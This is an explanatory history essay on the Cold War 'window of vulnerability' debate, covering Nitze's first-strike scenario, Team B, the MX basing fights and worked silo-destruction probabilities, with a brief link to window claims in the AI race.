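# The window of vulnerability debate of the 1970s and 1980s, and claims of closing windows in the AI race

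## What was the window of vulnerability?

The window of vulnerability was a predicted period when the Soviet Union would be able to destroy most of the United States' land-based nuclear missiles in a single attack. An influential group of American defense experts and politicians made the prediction, and many of them belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending. They expected the danger to begin in the early 1980s and last until new American missiles entered service later in the decade. The idea figured in the fight over the SALT II arms limitation treaty and in the decision to build a large new missile, the MX. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared the claim with Soviet documents and concluded that the window had never existed.

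### The forces and the terms

The United States deployed its long-range nuclear weapons on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles, and bombers, known together as the triad. By the late 1960s, it had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos on the Great Plains and 656 missiles on 41 submarines, according to *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024). An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and a submarine missile about half that.

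The three carriers survive an attack in different ways. A silo cannot move and the enemy knows where it is, so the missile inside depends on concrete and steel for protection. A submarine at sea survives by staying hidden. Bombers can take off on warning, and their commanders can call them back if the warning is false, which nobody can do with a launched missile.

A counterforce strike is a nuclear attack on the other side's weapons rather than its cities. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Deterrence between the superpowers rested on second-strike capability, because a government that expects ruinous retaliation has little reason to attack, no matter how many enemy missiles it could destroy first.

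Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends above all on how close it lands. Von Hippel describes silos able to withstand a blast pressure of 2,000 pounds per square inch, more than 130 times normal air pressure, and says Soviet missiles needed an accuracy of about 1,000 feet (300 meters) against them. The standard measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads aimed at a point will land, though some of the others may land far outside it.

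If the misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance r is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). If r is 300 meters, a warhead with a CEP of 600 meters has about a 16 percent chance of landing close enough. At a CEP of 300 meters the chance is 50 percent, and at 150 meters it is 94 percent. Two warheads per silo raise these chances to 29, 75 and more than 99 percent, provided that both arrive and the first does not disturb the second. This sensitivity to accuracy explains much about the later quarrel. Podvig notes that different assumptions about Soviet accuracy led American analysts to dramatically different conclusions about what the Soviet buildup was for.

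Throw-weight is the payload a missile can deliver. In the 1970s, American analysts used it as a rough guide to how many warheads a missile might one day carry. The Soviet Union was well ahead by this measure because it built bigger missiles. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of the defense official Paul Nitze, the largest Soviet missile, which the Americans called the SS-18, was about 33 meters long, while the American Minuteman III was about 18 meters long.

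### Why multiple warheads made silos tempting

Until around 1970 an ICBM generally threatened one target. Then both countries began to fit their missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Of the three new Soviet missiles of the 1970s, the SS-17 carried four warheads in its basic version, the SS-19 six and the SS-18 eight. A later version of the SS-18 carried ten.

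A made-up example shows how this changed the incentives. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and two warheads aimed at one silo have a 90 percent chance of destroying it. If every missile has a single warhead, a country that fires its whole force can attack 50 silos and destroy 45. Striking first would leave it with no missiles and its enemy with 55.

If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to aim two warheads at each of the 100 silos. It destroys 90 of them, keeps 80 missiles in reserve and faces 10 surviving missiles. The silos and the missiles' accuracy are the same as before, but each missile is now both a better weapon and a more valuable target, because two attacking warheads can destroy ten. Each government can also see that the other can make the same calculation, which gives both a reason to fire first in a crisis.

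By the same logic, a missile with fewer warheads is a less attractive target. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to cut the warheads on each Minuteman III from three to one. According to von Hippel, it did so because an attacker would then have to use more than one warhead, on average, for every warhead it destroyed.

But the example leaves out submarines and bombers. A country that loses 90 of its 100 silos may still have hundreds of warheads at sea, and much of the argument over the window of vulnerability was about how reassuring those warheads were.

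### The claim

By the late 1970s, the argument was roughly that the Soviet Union was deploying large numbers of increasingly accurate MIRVed ICBMs, which would threaten American silos from the early 1980s. According to a formulation of the time that Podvig quotes, the Soviets would shortly be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of their own 1,400. The American missiles meant to correct this would arrive only in the mid to late 1980s. Until then, the argument went, Soviet leaders could exploit their advantage, if not by attacking then by challenging the United States around the world and expanding their area of influence.

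Aiming two warheads at each of 1,000 Minuteman silos would take 2,000 warheads, or 200 missiles carrying ten each, which is close to the figure of 210. The harder questions were whether the warheads would land close enough to the silos and what would follow if they did.

Nobody argued that the United States would be left without nuclear weapons. Podvig points out that the country kept its lead in total strategic warheads, and that American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the rest of the triad could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value. But Nitze argued that a president left with weapons suited mainly to destroying cities would not dare to use them, because the Soviets could destroy American cities in return.

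The window was the gap between the date when Soviet missiles were expected to be good enough to threaten the American Minuteman force and the date when the American remedy was expected to be ready. If either forecast changed, so did the length of the window. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in September 1978 that in "less than five years" Minuteman would no longer be the secure second-strike force its designers had intended. By that estimate, the window would open before the autumn of 1983. Three months later, Nitze told an audience in Chicago that the United States did not expect to deploy the MX before 1985. The two forecasts imply a window of at least 15 months.

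Earlier plans had left a smaller gap. *Case for the MX* (1980), an article from the Air Force's Air University, says the MX was originally scheduled for first deployment in fiscal year 1984. Planners set that date when they did not expect a Soviet threat to the silos until the late 1970s or early 1980s. President Ford moved the schedule up by a year after Soviet progress appeared to be faster than expected, but the MX did not enter service until 1986.

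### From the first Soviet MIRVs to the Scowcroft report

The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed ICBM in 1974. The United States was then finishing deployment of the MIRVed Minuteman III, which gave it about 2,200 ICBM warheads. According to Podvig, the Soviets were catching up at about this time and adding some 500 warheads a year. The first SALT agreement, signed in 1972, did not limit MIRVs.

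The public argument took shape in 1976. In January Nitze warned in *Foreign Affairs* of a growing Soviet advantage. Later that year George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let Team B, a panel of outside experts that included Nitze, reassess the agency's evidence on Soviet forces and intentions. The Committee on the Present Danger also began its work that year. Its members at first argued by comparing the throw-weight each side would have left after an initial attack. Podvig describes how this argument gradually became one about the vulnerability of the silos.

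In October 1977 the Soviet Union began flight tests of more accurate versions of its three new missiles. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Ronald Reagan, a member of the Committee, defeated Carter in November 1980.

The remedy proved harder to agree on than the problem. The Pentagon had planned to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters, so an attacker would not know which to hit. The plan also called for 8,000 miles of special road, according to von Hippel. Nevada and Utah, where the missiles were to go, rejected it. On 2 October 1981 Reagan announced his own program, which *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1981) describes as 100 MX missiles, the first 36 of them in existing silos, and "no multiple shelter plan."

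The next proposal, to pack the silos tightly together, was rejected by Congress in December 1982 (*Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). On 3 January 1983 Reagan appointed a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to review the ICBM force and where to base it (Reagan Library, 1983). The commission held 28 full meetings and spoke with more than 200 technical experts before writing the covering letter to its report, dated 6 April (President's Commission on Strategic Forces, 1983). The report came out on 11 April, according to Miller's *Leaning on Scowcroft*.

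Reagan endorsed it eight days later. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes his summary of the recommendation to put 100 MX missiles, by then renamed Peacekeeper, in existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming. The vulnerability of such silos had started the argument, so the commission had to explain why putting new missiles in them was acceptable.

### The origin of the phrase

It is uncertain who coined "window of vulnerability." The earliest dated use that is easy to find is in Reagan's announcement of 2 October 1981: "A window of vulnerability is opening" (Reagan Library, 1981). He probably did not invent the phrase, since TIME's *Closing a Window, Slowly*, published the following week, put it in quotation marks and treated it as a concept that already worried defense planners. The idea itself is older, as Nitze and Bundy were both putting dates on the problem in 1978.

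Air & Space Forces Magazine called the idea the "window of vulnerability/opportunity" thesis. "Opportunity" described the same period as the Soviets would see it if they held the advantage. The magazine added that the thesis was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority could be cited in support of it. The lack of Soviet sources is weak evidence against the thesis, because a government that planned to exploit such a period would be unlikely to announce it. But it does mean that the claim about how the Soviets saw the period was, at the time, an American inference.

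### Five steps in a window claim

People could accept one part of the argument and reject the rest. Bundy called Minuteman's vulnerability "unpleasantly real" but, in the same letter, described the scenarios of a Soviet first strike as "highly implausible." Dividing a window claim into five steps helps show where such disagreements lie, though the participants did not use this division themselves.

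1. The rival has the capability, or will soon have it. For the missiles this meant enough Soviet warheads of sufficient accuracy by the early 1980s.
2. The capability would work against its target. Hitting a test range with one missile at a time is a different task from destroying a thousand silos in one coordinated attack that nobody has ever rehearsed in full.
3. The rival could use the result for gain. Empty silos are worth little to an attacker who then loses his own cities, so the claim needs some account of how the Soviets would win a war, or at least a crisis.
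4. The advantage is temporary. This step supplies the deadline. Without it the United States would have had a lasting weakness, which is a reason for steady repair and not for alarm about particular years.
5. The proposed action shortens the danger without creating a worse one. A new missile that arrives after the window has closed fails this test, and so does one that gives the other side a stronger reason to strike first.

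The case for urgent action requires all five steps to hold, so it is weaker than it seems when presented as a single fact about missiles. A person who gives each step an 80 percent chance, granted the steps before it, should give the whole chain about 33 percent. Supporters of the MX could fairly reply that removing a one-in-three chance of nuclear blackmail, or even a much smaller one, is worth a great deal of money. But that reply makes the case depend more on the fifth step, because weapons built as insurance can also carry a small chance of catastrophe.

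Anyone who argues that a country has a short window to act before a rival's AI systems pull ahead, or before its own AI lead runs out, is making the same kind of argument and has to establish the same five things.

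## Why did the Committee on the Present Danger think the danger was near?

To argue that Soviet missiles would create a danger at a particular time, the Committee had to explain what Soviet leaders would gain from being able to destroy American missiles in their silos. Without that explanation, the threat to the silos was a problem for military engineers. Paul Nitze provided the explanation. He had drafted NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that argued for American rearmament, served as deputy secretary of defense under President Johnson, and spent five years on the SALT delegation before resigning in 1974.

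James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, worried about the silos before Nitze did. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's own history, he feared Soviet strategists would one day realize that Minuteman missiles were easy targets. Schlesinger wanted to use SALT to reduce the Soviet lead in throw-weight. Nitze added a scenario of what would happen after the silos were destroyed.

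### The scenario, move by move

Nitze set out most of the argument in "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente," which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1976. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the article, along with a letter in which he answered his critics, in *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the record of a hearing that April.

In this scenario, the war opens with a Soviet strike on American nuclear forces that deliberately avoids cities. The strike would still have killed many people. In 1974 Schlesinger told Congress that one version, with a single one-megaton warhead on each silo, might kill 800,000 Americans. The physicist Richard Garwin, in a paper for the hearing, cited later and more realistic estimates of 3.5 million to 22 million.

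The president would still have the submarines at sea and whatever bombers had escaped. But the submarine missiles of the day were too weak and inaccurate to destroy the Soviet missiles that remained in their silos, so in Nitze's account the president could do little with them except attack cities. (They could also have hit airfields, ports and army bases, so the choice was never quite so bare.)

Meanwhile the Soviet Union would have evacuated or sheltered its own city dwellers and kept a large reserve of missiles aimed at American cities. In his February 1976 letter to Senator Adlai Stevenson, Nitze reasoned that if the first strike killed 20 million Americans, and an attack on both forces and cities would kill at least 110 million, the president could either give in or retaliate and lose another 90 million people. Nitze's next article, published in *Foreign Policy* that winter, was called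 "Deterring Our Deterrent." The title sums up his argument that the American deterrent would survive the attack but the Soviet reserve would deter the president from using it.

Harold Brown, a physicist who later became Carter's defense secretary, had already pointed out in a talk in Moscow in March 1975 that the side losing an exchange of attacks on military targets could stop it by threatening the other side's cities. Each government would be holding the other's population hostage, and the number of missiles each had left would not determine which one backed down.

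Nitze pointed to Soviet civil defense. He wrote that the Soviet Union spent about $1 billion a year on it, against $80 million in the United States, and that a Soviet manual put the losses from an attack on cities at only 3 to 4 percent of the population. He conceded that the Soviets might be overestimating their program. Sidney Drell, a physicist at Stanford, thought the program was much less substantial than Nitze claimed. He knew of no evidence that the Soviets had ever rehearsed a mass evacuation, and he expected that some of the many émigrés would have mentioned one. He also noticed that the manuals had copied blast distances from American sources and changed miles to kilometers without converting the numbers. Nitze dismissed this as a clerical error.

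Nitze's asymmetry required the Soviets both to evacuate their cities and to catch the United States unprepared. This would have been difficult even with a working evacuation plan, because emptying the cities takes time and is hard to hide. American commanders would have had warning to send submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert. If the Soviets had skipped the evacuation to keep the advantage of surprise, their own people would still have been in the cities.

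The president might also have fired the Minuteman force before the Soviet warheads arrived. The National Security Archive (2019) describes how experts argued over this option during the Carter years and after. Garwin thought it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, who later served in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. A president would have had only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, which is a good reason to dislike the option. But Soviet planners could not rule it out, so they could not count on the missiles still being in their silos.

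### The throw-weight forecast

Nitze supported the scenario with calculations by T. K. Jones, who had been his technical adviser at SALT. Jones assumed that the Soviet Union attacked American nuclear forces and that the United States fired back to destroy as much of the remaining Soviet throw-weight as it could. He then compared what each side had left, with an allowance for bombers. Nitze preferred to measure the remaining forces by throw-weight because nearly all the targets left would be soft, and accuracy doesn't matter much against soft targets.

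| Year | Result of Jones's calculation |
|---|---|
| 1964 | The American advantage is at its greatest |
| 1968 | The two sides have about equal throw-weight before any exchange |
| 1970 | A Soviet attack would leave the United States substantially ahead |
| 1973 | The Soviet Union becomes able to end an exchange ahead |
| 1976 | The Soviet Union could increase its ratio of advantage by attacking first |
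| 1977 | After an exchange, the Soviet Union could strike Chinese, European and American targets and still have more throw-weight left than the United States |

Nitze expected the gap to grow under the Vladivostok accord of 1974, the outline for SALT II. The accord allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, but it did not limit throw-weight. He forecast a Soviet lead of at least three to one in missile throw-weight and two to one when bombers were included.

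His footnotes show how he calculated the Soviet reserve. He assumed that two warheads aimed at a silo had a 92 percent chance of destroying it and that each warhead took up about 2,000 pounds of throw-weight. An attack on 1,000 silos would then use about 4 million pounds. He expected Soviet MIRVed missiles to carry roughly 10 million pounds in all, which would leave about 6 million for later use. The 92 percent figure depended on a forecast average CEP of an eighth of a nautical mile, about 230 meters.

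Readers could not check Jones's full assumptions, which Nitze said he could not print for reasons of space and security. He asked readers to trust the trend. A group of scientists at Stanford complained that Nitze had ignored American bombers and submarines, but he correctly replied that Jones had included them.

Jan Lodal, a former member of Henry Kissinger's White House staff, made a better objection that April in *Assuring strategic stability* (1976). He disputed how much a Soviet lead in throw-weight mattered. Nitze's own testimony at the hearing helps show why it might not have mattered much. He said that the most numerous American warheads, those on Poseidon submarine missiles, each had less than twice the equivalent megatonnage of the Hiroshima bomb. Such a warhead adds very little to a country's total throw-weight but can still wreck the middle of a city.

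Nitze conceded that deterrence could continue "even if the ratios are unfavorable," provided that the weaker side kept enough warheads under working command to threaten a major part of the other side's military and industrial targets. This is close to what his opponents believed about the American submarine force. Jones's graphs, however, showed ratios and differences.

Jones's turning points of 1973, 1976 and 1977 also don't match the early 1980s window. That window came from a later argument about accurate missiles and silos, and the Committee already thought the danger was near before that argument appeared.

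### Why an attack was unnecessary

Nitze thought Soviet doctrine obliged Soviet leaders to exploit their advantage "through political or limited military means," though he did not think they wanted a nuclear war, even one they could win. If they believed that an American president would have to back down at the end of the scenario, they could take greater risks at the start of any crisis, such as one in the Middle East or Africa. The president could follow the same reasoning and would give way early.

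His main evidence was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the one real nuclear confrontation he could point to, in which he had taken part. He supposed that Soviet leaders had asked their generals how a nuclear war would turn out, learned that they would lose, and concluded that superiority was what counts in a confrontation. He thought their missile programs of the following years fit this explanation. But he added that "one cannot prove that this was the Soviet reasoning." His account also allowed for at least one other explanation of the outcome, since he recalled that the Americans had put much less weight on nuclear superiority than on their control of the sea lanes to Cuba and their advantage in conventional forces.

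In his Moscow talk, Brown had also said that coercion depended on "a weakness of will more than a weakness of weapons systems." He thought any difference between the two sides' losses would be very small beside the devastation of both, and he expected that everyone would soon see this and that a lead would lose its coercive value. The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar case in 1980. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, he argued that striking first could bring a political gain only if both sides kept to military targets throughout and the side with more missiles left won without losing its cities. Nitze thought Jervis was assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did.

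The central disagreement was over the coercion argument, which more missile data could not settle because it depended on what Soviet leaders believed an American president believed. The Stanford scientists worried that Nitze was damaging American credibility by making this argument. Experts who say publicly that their president would have to yield do give an opponent a reason to test him. Nitze replied that calling nuclear war unthinkable did not help credibility either, but that open discussion followed by new weapons would.

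Nitze also had an argument that did not depend on blackmail. In a letter of March 1978 he compared vulnerable missiles with the mobilization plans of 1914, when each European power feared that it would lose a war by starting late. Missiles that an enemy can destroy with only part of its own force create similar pressure to act early in a crisis. This argument is stronger, but it applies to both countries. By Nitze's figures, the Soviets kept 75 percent of their nuclear yield in land-based missiles, against 25 percent for the Americans, and he wanted more accurate American missiles that would threaten them. He hoped the Soviets would respond by moving to submarines and mobile launchers, which would have made both sides safer, but the Soviets might also have become quicker to fire.

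### The Committee and Team B

The Committee began meeting on 12 March 1976 and held its official founding meeting on 19 October, according to the Online Archive of California. It went public on 11 November, nine days after Carter won the presidency. Eugene Rostow, a former undersecretary of state, presided over the news conference, where members urged Carter to raise defense spending and halt what a spokesman called a "slide toward war" (Nelson, 1976, for the Associated Press).

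The Committee's founding statement, "Common Sense and the Common Danger," named a "Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup" as the principal threat. The Committee also distrusted arms control. The Hoover Institution, which holds the Committee's records, connects its founding with a fear that the SALT treaties might freeze the United States in inferiority.

The committee's prominent membership made these views hard to dismiss as fringe. Members included Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson; David Packard, a deputy defense secretary under Nixon; the union leader Lane Kirkland; the retired admiral Elmo Zumwalt; the physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner; and the novelist Saul Bellow. More than 30 members later held posts in the Reagan administration.

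The Committee then published "What Is the Soviet Union Up To?" (1977), a pamphlet on Soviet aims, and later "Is America Becoming Number 2?", which the Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992* date to 5 October 1978. Rostow brought the same message to the Senate in March 1978. In his testimony, which the Journal of Civil Defense (1978) printed, he compared the mood in Washington with the 1930s and said that the success of a policy is measured by the catastrophes that do not happen. There is some truth in that, but it also means that no quiet year could count against the Committee, because the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether a policy prevented it or nobody had planned it.

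Team B gave the Committee's view of Soviet aims semi-official standing. In 1975 CIA director William Colby refused a request for an outside review of the agency's estimates. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved one in May 1976. One of its panels studied Soviet air defenses, and another argued for higher estimates of missile accuracy. The third panel, which became famous, studied Soviet objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led it, and Nitze was among its advisers. It concluded that Soviet leaders did not accept mutual assured destruction and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Somebody leaked its findings to the press shortly after the election.

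Pipes accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet planners thought as Americans did. He noted that the Soviets were building powerful, accurate MIRVed missiles, which make sense against silos but are unnecessary against cities. He made the case to a wider public in his *Commentary* article *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War*, which opens with an interview that Paul Warnke, Carter's new arms control director, had given to the *New Republic*. Warnke believed that nobody could win such a war and that the United States should try to persuade the Soviets of this.

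Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and Soviet specialist who had served with Nitze on the SALT delegation, answered this argument in 1978. He cited the Soviet military's internal writings as evidence that the political leadership had accepted mutual deterrence. The political scientist Richard Betts later observed that the two sides were arguing about different things. Soviet plans for fighting a war were offensive, but there was much evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid war at nearly any cost. Pipes was comparing Soviet war plans with American political statements.

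Pipes's inference from weapons to aims is also flawed, because it would imply that American leaders were planning to win a nuclear war too. According to a congressional study that Nitze cited in his January article, the United States had a four-to-one lead at that time in the ability of its missiles to destroy hardened targets.

Some of Team B's forecasts were wrong. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235. Warnke later complained that its members had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm," and Bush came to think that the method was open to manipulation. The CIA was not necessarily right about everything, and an outside check on a secret estimate is sensible. But the administration let outspoken critics of détente choose the reviewers, who came from one side of the argument.

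### From Plains to the SALT II debate

Nitze was a Democrat and hoped for a post under Carter. On 26 July 1976 he joined a group of advisers who met Carter at his mother's house in Plains, Georgia. Warnke told Carter that the present situation was "not too bad" and that a SALT II agreement was the best way to keep it that way. Without one, he said, political pressure would force the United States to answer Soviet programs with new weapons, even though they would be militarily meaningless.

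Nitze disagreed with most of this. He cited a calculation that, by the mid-1980s, American retaliation for a Soviet attack would kill at most 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Brown and Cyrus Vance, the future secretary of state, replied that this was a worst case based on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting. Even if the figure was right, 4.5 percent was 11 or 12 million people, and Nitze was asking Carter to believe that Soviet leaders might accept that many deaths to gain an advantage.

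Carter gave the senior jobs to others. He nominated Warnke to run the arms control agency and negotiate SALT II. Nitze testified against Warnke, his former colleague, so bitterly that he seemed to call himself the better American, though he later said he had misheard the question. In March 1977 the Senate confirmed Warnke as negotiator by 58 votes to 40. A treaty would need 67, so Carter knew from then on that he was short of votes.

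Nitze kept pressing the administration in private, and in August 1977 he and Brown disagreed over how much the relative death tolls in a nuclear war mattered. Nitze held that a war that killed 100 million Soviets and 70 million Americans was different from one with the numbers reversed, and that the United States would act differently in the two cases. Brown told Carter that he could not distinguish between catastrophes of that size, and that the estimates were immensely uncertain. Still, he agreed to study what would happen after a long series of exchanges. Carter's advisers doubted Nitze's scenario, but they changed policy because of it and began planning limited nuclear strikes so that a president would never face the choice at its end.

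By 1979 Nitze had become the treaty's most formidable critic. In a letter to Senator Frank Church that September, he estimated that a Soviet attack using 35 percent of the Soviet Union's ICBM warheads would destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs, 35 percent of submarine missiles and half the bombers. On those figures, about 425 of the 656 submarine missiles would have survived, most of them with several warheads each. So he and the administration disagreed mainly about whether a president would retaliate, not whether the United States could. Most senators could not judge the figures because Congress had no access to the secret war plans, and Nitze spoke with the authority of someone who had seen such plans.

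A writer in The New York Review of Books replied to the treaty's opponents that, over the previous 20 years, the Soviet threat had seldom turned out worse than the official worst case and had usually turned out milder. One example was an alarm about vast Soviet missile defenses that lasted into the early 1970s. This record is a good reason to discount a worst case but not to ignore it, because the next alarm could still be right.

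The administration's defense of the treaty was close to its critics' position, since it asked senators to approve arms limitation partly by assuring them of more arms. *Reflections The SALT Process* describes Brown's testimony for the treaty, in which all his charts showed recent and planned improvements in both countries' nuclear arms. Carter gave up on ratification after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Nitze took the invasion as an example of the risk-taking he had predicted, though historians now tend to explain it by Soviet fear of losing a neighboring state.

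### The shelters and Reagan's decision

In January 1976, Nitze had proposed a way to make the missiles harder to destroy. The United States would build many cheap shelters in the western desert and move a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. A footnote gave an example with 10,000 shelters. The Soviets would need 8 million pounds of throw-weight to destroy 72 percent of them, twice what they needed to destroy 92 percent of the silos. Nitze estimated the cost at about $1.5 billion a year for eight to ten years.

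In 1979 Carter adopted the idea for the MX. Accounts of the final design usually give 4,600 shelters, or 23 for each of 200 missiles; von Hippel uses the round figure of 5,000. The scheme worked only if the Soviets could not add warheads faster than the Americans could add shelters. SALT II limited the SS-18 to ten warheads, which made Nitze's opposition to the treaty hard to understand. At that limit the 308 SS-18s could carry 3,080 warheads. Nitze assumed that each missile could carry 15,000 pounds and that a warhead able to destroy a shelter weighed 800 pounds. On those figures each missile could have carried 18 warheads, for a total of more than 5,500. When Vance asked him in June 1979 whether the limit was useful, Nitze said it was not, because the Soviets would probably not load that many before the treaty expired at the end of 1985. He may have been right about those years, but the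 shelters were meant to last longer.

Reagan made the argument part of his campaign. In a speech on 18 August 1980, he quoted Nitze's line that Soviet leaders did not want war but wanted the world, and said the strategic balance was moving against the United States. After he won, the Federation of American Scientists warned that the new administration, in its hurry to protect land-based missiles, could weaken the submarine force, the country's main deterrent. Reagan's strategists wanted to amend the treaty that restricted missile defenses, and looser limits would also have let the Soviets build defenses against American submarine missiles. Caspar Weinberger, his defense secretary, told the Senate that correcting the nuclear imbalance was among his highest priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous Decade*.

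The program that Reagan announced in October 1981 did not fit the warning he gave with it. He revived the B-1 bomber, which Carter had canceled in 1977, and kept the MX, the missile that was supposed to close the window. But he dropped the shelters, the one part of the plan that Nitze had designed to protect the missiles, and proposed to put the first 36 MX missiles in existing silos. TIME reported serious doubts about whether he had closed the window. If Soviet warheads could destroy those silos, two would now destroy ten American warheads instead of three. Congress rejected closely packed silos in December 1982, 14 months after Reagan had said that the window was opening, and the United States still had no agreed place to put the MX.

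## Could a Soviet strike have destroyed the American missiles?

The officials who planned shelters and closely packed silos for the MX assumed that missiles in ordinary silos would not survive a Soviet attack. The American intelligence agencies judged in their joint National Intelligence Estimate for 1981, which Podvig quotes, that two Soviet warheads aimed at each Minuteman silo would destroy about 75 to 80 percent of the silos, and that the figure would reach about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

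Figures like these come from a short calculation whose result depends mostly on the accuracy of the Soviet missiles, which the agencies overestimated. The calculation also leaves out much that could go wrong in a real attack.

### Calculating the damage

Blast pressure weakens with distance. For any pairing of warhead and silo there is a greatest distance at which the blast will still break the silo, which analysts call the lethal radius (LR). The calculation treats a silo inside that distance as destroyed and a silo outside it as unharmed. If a warhead arrives and explodes, the bell-curve formula, with the lethal radius as the distance, gives its chance of destroying the silo:

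P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

The lethal radius depends on the warhead's yield and the silo's hardness. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, a *Scientific American* article, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) put it at roughly 300 meters for a half-megaton warhead and a silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). They gave a 550-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 0.14 nautical miles (about 260 meters) a 63 percent chance of destroying such a silo, which implies a lethal radius of about 310 meters. Podvig assumed that Minuteman silos would fail at 1,500 psi, which makes the attacker's task easier. Because the lethal radius scales with the cube root of yield divided by hardness, it would be about 330 meters for half a megaton and 1,500 psi.

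Because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, accuracy matters much more than explosive power. Doubling the yield extends the lethal radius by only 26 percent, and an attacker would need eight times the yield to match the effect of halving the CEP. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) gives the example of a one-megaton warhead aimed at a silo hardened to 2,000 psi. Reducing the warhead's CEP from 1,200 feet to 600 feet raises its chance of destroying the silo from less than 50 percent to almost 90 percent.

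Some missiles fail to leave their silos and some warheads fail to explode. If R is the share that work, a warhead's chance of destroying its target is R × P. An attacker who aims two warheads at a silo would take them from different missiles, so that one failure does not waste both. The silo then survives only if both warheads fail or miss, and the chance of destroying it is

1 − (1 − R × P)²

Suppose the CEP is 370 meters and 85 percent of the weapons work. The lethal radius divided by the CEP is 0.89, and its square is 0.80. One half raised to that power is 0.58, so P is 0.42. Multiplying by 0.85 gives a 0.36 chance that one warhead destroys the silo. The silo therefore has a 0.64 chance of surviving one warhead and a 0.41 chance of surviving two, so an attack with two warheads per silo would destroy about 59 percent of the silos. A third warhead per silo would raise this to about 74 percent.

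The table repeats the calculation for the accuracies that matter in this history, assuming a lethal radius of 330 meters and 85 percent reliability throughout. The percentages are worked examples from the formula, not published estimates.

| CEP | Where the accuracy figure comes from | Destroyed by one warhead | Destroyed by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet records, first SS-18 | 12% | 23% |
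| 470 m | American estimate of 1974, first Soviet MIRVed missiles | 25% | 43% |
| 400 m | American estimate after 1976, same missiles | 32% | 54% |
| 370 m | Soviet records, improved SS-18 | 36% | 59% |
| 280 m | American estimate, improved missiles, less accurate end | 53% | 77% |
| 220 m | American estimate, improved missiles, more accurate end | 67% | 89% |

These percentages are approximate. The Congressional Budget Office's example implies a smaller lethal radius, about 290 meters after the same conversion, which would lower the 59 percent to about 50. But the choice of CEP matters much more than the choice of blast model. Reducing the CEP from 370 to 220 meters lowers the number of surviving silos from about 410 per thousand to about 110.

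### The American estimates

Official warnings about the silos predated the Committee on the Present Danger. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, traces them to the 1969 Senate debate on missile defense, when the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, presented projections of the threat. Foster and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, repeated the warning in 1971 and 1972.

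The intelligence agencies were less alarmed. When the first Soviet MIRVed missiles entered service in 1974, analysts judged that their CEP was no better than about 470 meters and that the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might reach 280 meters. These estimates implied that the Soviet Union would probably have no significant ability to destroy silos until the mid to late 1980s.

One of the Team B panels challenged the accuracy estimate in 1976. The agencies resisted at first but later generally assumed an accuracy of about 400 meters for the missiles already deployed. Podvig considers this a minor change in itself. In the worked example, it raises the damage from 43 to 54 percent, which would still leave the United States with more than 400 ICBMs.

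The flight tests that began in October 1977 had a larger effect. American analysts apparently mistook the improved SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 for the generation they had expected in the early to mid-1980s, and credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 meters. The formula gives 89 and 77 percent for those two figures, almost exactly the range in the 1981 estimate. The agencies' error was therefore in the accuracy they assumed, not in their arithmetic.

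The estimate for 1978 projected that by 1988 a two-warhead attack would leave no more than about 17 of the 1,000 American silo-based missiles. If Soviet missiles were 85 percent reliable, about 22 American missiles would survive even if no warhead missed. The forecast could therefore be right only if Soviet missiles were more reliable, or if the Soviets could replace failed missiles during the attack. The Congressional Budget Office thought such replacement would be particularly demanding, because the substitute warheads would have to arrive when the failed ones had been due.

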